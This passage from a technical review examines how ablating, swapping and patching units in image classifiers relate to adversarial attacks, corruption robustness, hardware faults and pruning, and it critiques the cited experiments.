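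Noise may lower the correlation further. Most of the random orders ended after fewer than 1,500 removals, so a typical filter among the 17,216 had fewer than about 260 real measurements, each on 128 images. Most filters have values close to zero, so chance could easily decide their ranking. Ghorbani and Zou checked their shortcut against fuller sampling and found a rank correlation of 0.988, but they used SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters that they had trained to classify gender from photographs of faces.

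Pooling the layers could have the opposite effect if the attack's top filters were mostly in early layers, as those for accuracy were.

The removal results are easier to interpret than the correlation, although the subtraction affected them too. It steered the search away from filters that the classifier needs, so the small loss of clean accuracy was partly a result of the method. The experiment still shows that a small set of filters can be essential to one attack and much less important to the classifier.

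### The case for adaptive attacks

Ghorbani and Zou measured the 0.1% success rate on images they had attacked using the intact network. They acknowledge that an adaptive attack still works on the edited network. The first attack therefore relied on the 16 filters, but they were not the source of the weakness.

An edit can look much more effective than it is, as an invented example shows. An image has a margin of 2. The largest perturbation allowed can lower that margin by 2.6 through filter P or by 2.3 through filter Q, but not through both at once. The attack uses P. Suppose that removing P leaves the margin at 2. The old perturbation then fails, so the network looks robust, but a new one through Q still flips the answer. If the effect is proportional to the size of the perturbation, removing P has raised the smallest successful perturbation only from 77% to 87% of the allowed size.

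An old perturbation can also fail just because the network has changed. A long targeted attack tunes its perturbation to one set of weights, and many small edits to those weights might make it fail. Removing 16 other filters whose loss also lowers clean accuracy by seven points would show how much the choice of filters mattered.

After Ghorbani and Zou removed the 16 filters from Inception-v3, attacks they computed on other architectures succeeded 37% less often on average. Those attacks were never tuned to Inception-v3, so the filters seem to matter beyond the attack that identified them. But removing them protects only against an attacker who has no access to the edited network.

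Removing filters worked better as a repair where there was no attacker. The SqueezeNet gender classifier was right on only 54.7% of photographs of Black women. Ghorbani and Zou removed the filters that lowered its accuracy on a test set balanced by race and gender, and its accuracy on Black women rose to 81.9%. Unlike a fixed set of photographs, an attacker can respond to a repair by looking for another way to fool the classifier. This happened to the channel-suppression method CAS once attacks targeted its extra classifier.

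An adaptive test of a suspected group of units would go as follows:

1. Remove the units and leave the other weights alone.
2. Compute new attacks, using the edited network's own gradients.
3. Find the smallest perturbation that flips each image, and compare it with the smallest one that flips the same image in the intact network.
4. Repeat all this after removing other units that cost the same amount of clean accuracy.

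If the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier grows much more when the suspected units are removed or swapped than when other units are, the suspected units were a weak point. Unit B in the three-unit example would probably pass this test, since zeroing it made the image much harder to attack.

### Swapping attacked channels into a clean run

Removing a filter takes away its normal signal along with whatever the attack did to it. In *Investigating and unmasking feature-level vulnerabilities of CNNs to adversarial perturbations*, Coppola and Lee separated these two effects. They ran a clean image and its attacked version through the network and recorded the first convolutional layer's output for each. They then replaced a few of the clean channels with their attacked versions and passed the result through the remaining layers. They used only images that the network classified correctly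 when clean, so any error came from the swapped channels.

| Network and images | Channels in the first layer | Accuracy lost by swapping the most harmful channels |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, handwritten 3s and 7s | 16 | Little with one channel, over 70 points with seven |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 16 | Up to 19 points with one channel, over 90 with three |
| EfficientNetV2, ten ImageNet classes | 32 | Over 50 points with four |

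The attack was Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It lowered all three networks' accuracy to zero when every channel received the attacked image.

ResNet-20's first layer has 560 possible sets of three channels, and swapping most of them did little harm. The worst set did far more harm than its three channels did separately, which was at most 19 points each, or 57 in total. The margin can explain this difference. If an image has a margin of 2.5 and each swapped channel lowers it by 1, no single swap changes the answer, but all three together do. So a channel that seems harmless alone may still be part of a damaging set.

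Coppola and Lee repeated the experiment on ResNet-20 with two other attacks, Carlini-Wagner and HopSkipJump, the latter of which uses only the network's predictions. Both attacks reduced accuracy to below 2% when they affected every channel, but swapping channels caused comparable damage only when it included nearly all 16. They conclude that these attacks spread their effect over more channels.

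Another explanation is that Carlini-Wagner looks for the smallest perturbation that works, so it barely crosses the decision boundary. If it lowers a margin of 2.5 by 2.6, leaving out any channel that contributes more than 0.1 makes it fail. Auto-PGD can use its full pixel allowance, and if it lowers the same margin by 20, three channels that carry a sixth of the effect are enough for it to succeed. The number of channels needed may depend more on how far an attack overshoots the boundary than on how widely its effect spreads across channels.

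The combinations of channels that did the most harm, measured by the change in class scores, were nearly the same for all three attacks. Some first-layer channels therefore seem to be weak points for several kinds of attack, which extends what Ghorbani and Zou showed with one attack. But the results may be similar across attacks because the later layers amplify any change in those channels.

### Kernel size as a shared cause

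Coppola and Lee found that channels with larger kernels tended to be more vulnerable. They measured the size of a kernel, which is a filter's grid of weights, by its $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. This size had what they call a strong correlation with the channels' vulnerability ranking. They suggest that larger weights amplify the adversarial noise more.

Doubling a kernel's weights doubles both the channel's clean output and the change an attacker can make to it. Unless later layers compensate, it also doubles the effect of removing the channel. Large kernel weights could therefore make the same channels rank high in both clean ablation and vulnerability, much as the shared weight $v_k$ does in the last layer.

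Amplification is a doubtful explanation for ResNet-20, however, because its standard design has batch normalisation after each convolution. Doubling a kernel's weights would also double the stored standard deviation that batch normalisation divides by, so the increase would cancel out. Large kernel weights may instead be a sign that the network relies heavily on the channel, because common training methods gradually shrink weights that contribute little.

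The correlation also rests on fewer independent points than the plots show. Coppola and Lee plotted each channel once for every number of swapped channels from 1 to 15, but a channel's ranking hardly changed with that number, so ResNet-20 effectively provides only 16 independent points, one per channel. With so few, a correlation of about 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative, would arise by chance roughly one time in 20.

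Chen and colleagues found that size mattered for individual weights as well. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell sharply when they disturbed the largest 10% of weights by only 5%, while disturbing other weights had a negligible effect. But on a harder set of images, the smallest 10% also became sensitive when they disturbed every weight by the same absolute amount.

Coppola and Lee did not remove the same channels on clean images, so their study can't show whether the most vulnerable channels are also high-impact units. Testing this in ResNet-20 would take only 16 mean ablations. A strong correlation between the resulting accuracy drops and the swapping results would support the claim, particularly if it held among channels with similar kernel sizes. The comparison would also avoid the problem of pooling results across layers, since all 16 channels are in the same layer.

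### Patching clean activations into an attacked run

Activation patching usually means copying part of a network's activity from one run into another. Rathi and Yu, in *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?*, a student report from Stanford, used it in the opposite direction to Coppola and Lee. They ran an attacked image through GoogLeNet, an older convolutional network, and restored one filter at a time to its output on the clean image. They measured

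$$\text{patch effect} = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{attacked}}}{d_{\text{clean}} - d_{\text{attacked}}}$$

where $d$ is the correct class's score minus the score of the class the attack aimed for. An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means a full recovery. For example, if $d$ is 10 on the clean image and −15 on the attacked one, a patch that raises it to −10 has an effect of 0.2. The network still gives the wrong answer.

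Over 256 images, the best filter for each image had an effect about 0.2 above the average filter's, and 184 different filters were best for at least one image. Rathi and Yu found 54 different best filters when they attacked one photograph towards 256 different classes, and 87 when they attacked 256 photographs towards one class. The filter that matters most therefore depends on both the photograph and the target class.

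Rathi and Yu also searched for small circuits of connected filters to restore together. Most had two or three filters and the largest had 11. On average, restoring a circuit recovered only 26% of the difference in scores, so their conclusion that the attack's effect is localised in one filter or a small circuit is too strong.

A further test altered each attacked image slightly so that its best filter returned to its output on the original photograph. GoogLeNet then classified 21.86% of the images correctly, up from zero under attack but below its 74.22% on the originals. Restoring random filters in the same way would be a useful control, because almost any further change to the image might disrupt a finely tuned perturbation.

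All but two of the 256 best filters were in layer 32 or later. Rathi and Yu take this as evidence that attacks exploit late filters, but patching tends to favour late layers anyway. In the last layer, the score difference is a weighted sum, so the patch effects of all units add up to 1, and the best unit is the one with the largest share of the change. When one channel in an early layer is restored, the other attacked channels still carry the perturbation forward.

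### What removing, swapping and patching can each show

Coppola and Lee's finding that early channels looked so harmful need not contradict Rathi and Yu's finding about late filters. Swapping detects changes that are sufficient for an error, while patching, which restores clean channels, detects changes that are necessary for it. Suppose a classifier gets an image right by a margin of 2, and an attack changes two channels. If each change lowers the margin by 3, swapping in either attacked channel flips the answer, but restoring either one doesn't correct it, because the other change still leaves the margin at −1. If each change lowers the margin by 1.2, neither attacked channel flips the answer alone, but restoring either one corrects it.

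| Experiment | What a large effect shows | Why a small effect proves little |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a unit and reclassify attacked images | The existing attack fails without the unit | The unit may also support the correct class, or other units may carry the attack |
| Swap a unit's attacked output into a clean run | The change in this unit can do harm by itself | The change may do harm only together with others |
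| Patch a unit's clean output into an attacked run | The error depends on the change in this unit | Changes in other units may be enough |

Swapping and patching also create mixtures of activations that no image would produce, since a perturbation usually changes many channels at once. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a value from a clean run may not fit the other activations in an attacked run, and recommends combining patching with ablation and with patches of unrelated units. Patching can also target a direction in activation space, which would suit features that share units. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes patching one neuron as a special case of this.

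*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports an intervention on a convolutional network that goes far beyond anything an attacker could do. The researchers multiplied the outputs of eight filters associated with a target class by 30, 50 or 70. This switched the prediction to that class in 76.3% of trials, compared with 6.7% for random filters. The chosen filters can therefore change the prediction, but the experiment doesn't show whether a small change to the image could excite them nearly as much.

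### Interventions in vision transformers

*Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) based a defence, NeuroShield-ViT, on its observation about neurons that are important only on attacked images. The researchers ranked neurons by activation times gradient on pairs of clean and attacked images. They selected the neurons that ranked near the top only on the attacked images and multiplied their outputs by 0.1. The table shows the results for ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, on 100 ImageNet classes.

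| Test images | Accuracy without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 88.0% | 85.7% |
| One-step attack | 68.0% | 72.3% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 20.2% | 70.3% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 11.7% | 71.3% |

Like Ghorbani and Zou, they found units whose suppression defeated an existing attack with little loss of clean accuracy. The selection again favoured units that matter less on clean images. Suppressing neurons chosen with images from ten classes still raised accuracy under 100-step PGD to 60.0% on the 100-class set, so the effect doesn't depend on knowing the exact classes.

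But the paper reports no attack recomputed on the edited network, and the pattern of gains is suspicious because it is what we would expect if the edit mainly spoiled finely tuned perturbations. The defence helped greatly against the long attacks, which tune their perturbations most closely to the intact network, but much less against the one-step attack. Across four transformers, accuracy under the one-step attack changed by between −1.0 and +4.3 points on these classes. The researchers mention gradient masking as a possible explanation for the one-step results: the defence may hide the gradients an attacker needs without making the network more robust.

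The best evidence that a transformer has a separable route for an attack comes from a very different kind of attack, in which someone writes a misleading word on a picture. These typographic attacks can make CLIP, which matches images with text, mistake a photographed object for something else. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, traced them in a version of CLIP. They patched the connections between the model's components one by one, using pairs of photographs with and without the added word, and kept the connections that mattered for the wrong answer.

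They then estimated the direction in which the added text shifted each component's output, and subtracted the part of the output in that direction when classifying new images. With large text, the attack's success rate fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while clean ImageNet accuracy fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. With text placed around the picture like a frame, the success rate fell from 39.5% to 3.1%, but clean accuracy dropped by about seven points. Intervening on random circuits of the same size did not have this effect, so general damage to the network can't explain the results.

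*Dyslexify* (2025) found a similar separation using whole attention heads, the components that move information between image patches. It defends CLIP by removing what selected heads add to the class token, CLIP's summary of the whole image.

Misleading words are an easy case for this approach because reading text is a distinct ability that CLIP rarely needs to recognise an object, so suppressing it does little harm. Small pixel perturbations can work through many of the same features that the classifier uses for ordinary images, and removing those features would do more harm. Even in CLIP, the circuits that Żukowska and colleagues found for the same class from different samples of images shared only part of their connections, with overlaps of 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical. They interpret this as redundancy, and redundant connections could let an adaptive attack bypass the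 suppressed units.

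## Robustness to corrupted images, noise and damaged weights

An attacker picks the most harmful change to an image, while bad weather and failing memory chips cause random damage, so a unit can be a weak point for one kind of damage but not another. In convolutional networks from 2020, spreading class information over more units improved accuracy on corrupted images but made attacks more effective. When the damage is inside the network, the units whose removal hurts the classifier most are weak points almost by definition, though mainly for faults that silence a unit.

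### Training networks to be more or less selective

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, changed how selective a network's units were through training, without removing any. They measured selectivity with the same index as Morcos and colleagues. The networks minimised

$$\text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

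where $\mu_{SI}$ is the average selectivity of the units, taken first within each layer and then across layers. A negative $\alpha$ discourages selectivity and a positive one encourages it. The final layer was exempt, because class scores have to be selective.

They trained 20 copies of ResNet-18 at each setting on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and tested them on 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. Average accuracy on the corrupted images was 13.5% with ordinary training and 17% with $\alpha = -2$. Lowering selectivity helped with all 15 corruptions in ResNet-18, 14 of 15 in ResNet-50, and 14 of 19 in a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. Raising selectivity slightly made no difference, but raising it further did harm. Lower selectivity can also raise accuracy on clean images, but the pattern was mostly the same when they divided corrupted accuracy by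 clean accuracy.

The effect was reversed under adversarial attack. In all three architectures, networks with less selective units lost more accuracy to a one-step attack and to PGD, once the perturbations were large enough to outweigh differences in clean accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos show the size of this effect only in graphs. Training for robustness also changed selectivity, since adversarial training made units more selective and AugMix, which trains on mixtures of altered images, made them less selective. Selectivity had no effect on accuracy for ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong.

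The evidence on attacks is weaker than the evidence on corruptions. The PGD attack could change each pixel by up to 16/255 of its range, but at 0.0001 per step, it would need about 627 steps to reach that limit. One analysis used 40 steps, enough to cover about a sixteenth of the allowed distance. Strong attacks designed against ordinary networks also did less harm to the selective ones, so hidden gradients can't fully explain the result. A stronger adaptive attack could still narrow the gap.

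### Why spreading information has opposite effects

Leavitt and Morcos explain the reversal through dimensionality. For each layer, they counted the independent directions needed to account for 95% of the variation in its outputs, then divided by the layer's total number of dimensions. They did the same for the changes that corruptions and attacks caused in those outputs.

In the early layers of less selective networks, activations for clean images spanned more dimensions, and so did the changes caused by corruptions and attacks. The increase was much larger for attacks than for corruptions. The units' responses to small image changes also varied less from image to image and from unit to unit. An attacker therefore has more units to work with on any given image, which Leavitt and Morcos call a larger attack surface.

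This explains the harm under attack better than the benefit under corruption, but averaging could explain both. In the invented example below, two networks classify the same image with a margin of 1.5. One relies on a few units and the other on many, and unit outputs can be negative.

| | Few units | Many units |
|---|---|---|
| Units that respond to the image | 10 | 100 |
| Weight of each unit | 1 | 0.2 |
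| Margin lost by removing one unit | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| Typical change in margin when noise shifts each unit by about 0.5 at random | 1.58 | 1.0 |
| Share of noisy copies misclassified | 17% | 7% |
| Margin lost when an attack shifts every unit by 0.1 in the harmful direction | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Answer under attack | Right | Wrong |

Random shifts in the units partly cancel, so their combined effect grows with the square root of the number of units. An attacker can make all the shifts harmful, so the effect grows in proportion to the number of units. Real corruptions probably fall in between, because corruptions such as blur shift many units in related ways.

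In this example, the network that depends more on individual units handles noise worse but is harder to attack. We would therefore need to specify the kind of damage before we could judge from a network's heavy dependence on single units whether it is fragile.

We can't apply this directly to high-impact units, because the 2018 ablation experiments showed that selectivity and impact are different properties. Leavitt and Morcos compared whole networks, so their results don't show which units inside a network account for the errors a corruption causes. Coppola and Lee's swapping experiment could be adapted to test this, by replacing one channel's output on a clean photograph with its output on a blurred copy. The resulting errors could then be compared with the drop in accuracy when that channel is removed.

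### Hardware faults

A hardware fault that sets a channel's output to zero has the same effect as zero ablation, so such a fault does the most damage in the channels whose ablation reduces accuracy most.

Engineers rank parts of a network by how much harm their errors do, and use the rankings to decide which parts to protect. *HarDNN* (2020) finds that errors in some feature maps are more likely to corrupt a network's output than errors in others. It proposes duplicating the filters that produce the most vulnerable maps, which adds much less overhead than duplicating the whole network. *FAT* (2020) describes a method that measures how much accuracy falls when each channel is stuck at a fixed value, then builds three copies of the most critical channels.

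*FAT* also trains networks to cope with simulated faults. One network needed 278 triplicated channels without this training, but only two with it, to limit the worst-case error from any single stuck channel to 13.84%.

Zero ablation is a poor guide to faults that make a unit output a wrong value other than zero. In the usual 32-bit number format, flipping one bit of 0.5 turns it into about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$, while flipping another changes it by less than a ten-millionth. *TreeFI* (2026) therefore groups values into ranges that respond similarly to bit flips before it estimates a network's reliability. A channel that outputs zero on every clean image has no ablation impact, but a fault that makes it output a huge number could still cause a misclassification. Ranking channels by ablation impact also leaves out how likely each fault is, and a channel with more stored weights has more bits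 that can flip.

Dangarikar and Merkel describe earlier work in which an attacker lowered accuracy by up to 99% by deliberately corrupting bits in memory, without knowing the model. Adversarial training made their own digit classifier less tolerant of faults. They suggest that this training moves the decision boundary away from the images and that faults push it back. But they did not measure any distances, and they say the result doesn't prove this explanation.

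Another possibility is that adversarial training makes a network depend more on single components. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) compared normally and adversarially trained versions of the language model GPT-2 small. Zeroing individual features had similar median effects in both, so there was no clear sign of greater dependence.

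### Are the largest weights the important ones?

Chen and colleagues studied damage to single weights in 2026. They divided a network's weights into ten equal bands by absolute value. They also zeroed weights one at a time and ranked them by the loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, only slightly more than a quarter of the largest 10% of weights were also among the 10% that reduced accuracy most when zeroed, compared with a tenth expected by chance.

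This figure probably understates the overlap in large networks. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, but accuracy on 6,000 test images can take only 6,001 different values, so a great many weights must tie in the ranking. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking is noisier for ResNets than for LeNet-5, a much smaller network.

They then changed every weight in a band at once, by adding or subtracting a fixed amount or by multiplying or dividing by a fixed factor. The table shows part of their results for ResNet-18. Mini-ImageNet has 100 classes.

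| Images | Change to the weights | Largest 10% | Next 10% | Smallest 10% | Random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Add | 45.2 | 14.7 | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Subtract | 38.4 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Multiply | 74.4 | 5.1 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Divide | 79.3 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Mini-ImageNet | Add | 32.9 | 17.6 | 1.1 | 10.7 |
| Mini-ImageNet | Subtract | 15.7 | 5.8 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
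| Mini-ImageNet | Multiply | 63.0 | 6.1 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Mini-ImageNet | Divide | 72.4 | 6.4 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

These figures are probably shares of the total effect, although the paper describes them as drops in accuracy in percentage points. For 15 of the 16 combinations of network, dataset and operation, the figures for the ten bands and the random group add up to 100, allowing for rounding, which separate drops in accuracy would be unlikely to do. Dividing the largest weights therefore probably accounted for 79% of the damage across the eleven tests, rather than lowering accuracy by 79 points.

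Changing the largest weights still does the most harm in almost every row. Multiplication and division exaggerate this, because they change large weights by a larger amount. Addition and subtraction give a fairer comparison, and with them the share for the largest weights on CIFAR-10 is still five to seven times the share for random weights.

The exception is subtraction on Mini-ImageNet, where three bands of fairly small weights each account for 21.4, more than the largest weights do. The three figures may be identical because accuracy fell to the same minimum each time, or because the table contains an error. Nothing similar appears with ResNet-50, and Chen and colleagues don't treat the importance of small weights as established.

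The smallest 10% of weights proved sensitive on Mini-ImageNet when they were all shifted by the same 0.04, but they may not matter individually, because equal shifts add up. If 58 of a filter's 576 weights rise by 0.04 and every input is 1, the filter's output rises by 2.3. Shifts of the same size with random signs would typically change the output by only about 0.3.

### What retraining can't repair

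Chen and colleagues also set each band to zero, froze it there and retrained the remaining weights for 20 passes through the training data. Without the largest 10% of weights, both ResNets stayed at about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is no better than guessing. They recovered from losing any other band. Within the largest 10%, the permanent damage came almost entirely from a narrow band around the top 0.1%. The paper's abstract gives a much smaller loss from removing the largest 10%, of 10–20%.

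Batch normalisation might explain this. Each channel has a learned scale $\gamma$, which usually starts at 1, far above most filter weights. ResNet-18 has about 4,800 of these scales, or 0.04% of its weights. The paper says the ranking left out biases but doesn't mention the scales. If the ranking included them, zeroing and freezing that narrow band would have cut off most of the network's channels, and retraining the other weights could not have reconnected them.

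This explanation would also fit the result for LeNet-5, which normally has no batch normalisation and whose accuracy stayed above chance. The experiment would then show the effect of removing most channels at once and give little evidence about unusually important single weights. Repeating it with the scales excluded would show whether this explanation is right.

### Does pruning preserve robustness?

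If the parts of a network that matter on clean images also provide its robustness, removing the other parts should preserve both clean-image accuracy and robustness. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues tested this with ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning, gradually setting the smallest weights to zero during training.

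| Weights removed | Clean accuracy | Classes whose accuracy changed significantly, relative to the overall change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 |

At the significance threshold used, about 50 of the 1,000 classes would pass the test by chance. The 68 classes that passed at the lowest level of pruning are therefore weak evidence, but the 637 that passed at the highest level are too many to be due to chance.

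Removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy on clean images by 5.3% of its original value. The relative loss was 40.1% on images with shot noise, a grainy pattern like that in photographs taken in poor light, but only 7.7% on images with altered brightness. The same drop in percentage points is a larger relative loss when accuracy starts low. Even so, the loss under shot noise would exceed the clean loss in percentage points if the unpruned networks classified more than about 10% of the noisy images correctly.

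So weights that seemed nearly useless on clean images collectively made a large difference on noisy ones. This may be because, as in the averaging example, a pruned network has fewer connections over which random noise can cancel out. A change in brightness affects all pixels together and doesn't cancel in this way, which would explain why pruning mattered less for brightness changes.

Hooker and colleagues also looked for images on which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from that of the unpruned ones. At 90% pruning, the answers differed on about a tenth of the test images. Unpruned networks classified 39.8% of a sample of these images correctly, compared with 76.8% of the whole test set. In a study with 85 participants, 43.6% of these images required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 8.9% of other images. About 20% had wrong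 or inadequate labels, compared with 9% of the others.

These are the images we would expect to flip first if pruning shifts many margins slightly, whichever weights it removes.

In an older study, *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker and colleagues chose which weights to remove by size instead of measuring their impact. Other selection methods can give different results. *Task dependent Deep LDA pruning of neural networks* (2018) removes feature dimensions that are irrelevant to the task, and its pruned networks were at least as robust to noise as the originals. They also tended to resist attacks better, but the attacks were computed on a separate ResNet-50. Attacks computed on the pruned networks themselves might have removed that advantage.

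Dangarikar and Merkel report that earlier studies also disagree about how pruning affects robustness to attacks. One study found that heavy pruning of small weights substantially reduced robustness, while another found that removing larger structures improved it. In their own digit classifier, pruning 80% of the weights and then retraining, including on attacked images, left clean accuracy at 98.3% and lowered accuracy under PGD attacks only from 91.2% to 89.6%. Handwritten digits are easy to classify, though, so a fifth of the weights may be enough.

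*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) proves that pruning improves certified robustness, a guaranteed limit on the harm from perturbations, in systems that learn to control movement. In one simulated task, robustness rose until about 40% of the weights were removed, after which the loss in ordinary performance outweighed the benefit. The gains were smaller and less consistent against targeted attacks. Stability alone is easy to guarantee, because a network with all its weights at zero gives the same answer to every input.

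More recent pruning methods for image classifiers take robustness into account when choosing which weights to keep. *S2AP* (2025) does this by making the scores used for that choice less sensitive to small changes. It reports better adversarial robustness and clean accuracy than the same pruning methods without this step, and tests the pruned networks on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. A ranking based only on clean accuracy can discard weights that matter little on clean photographs but a great deal on noisy ones.
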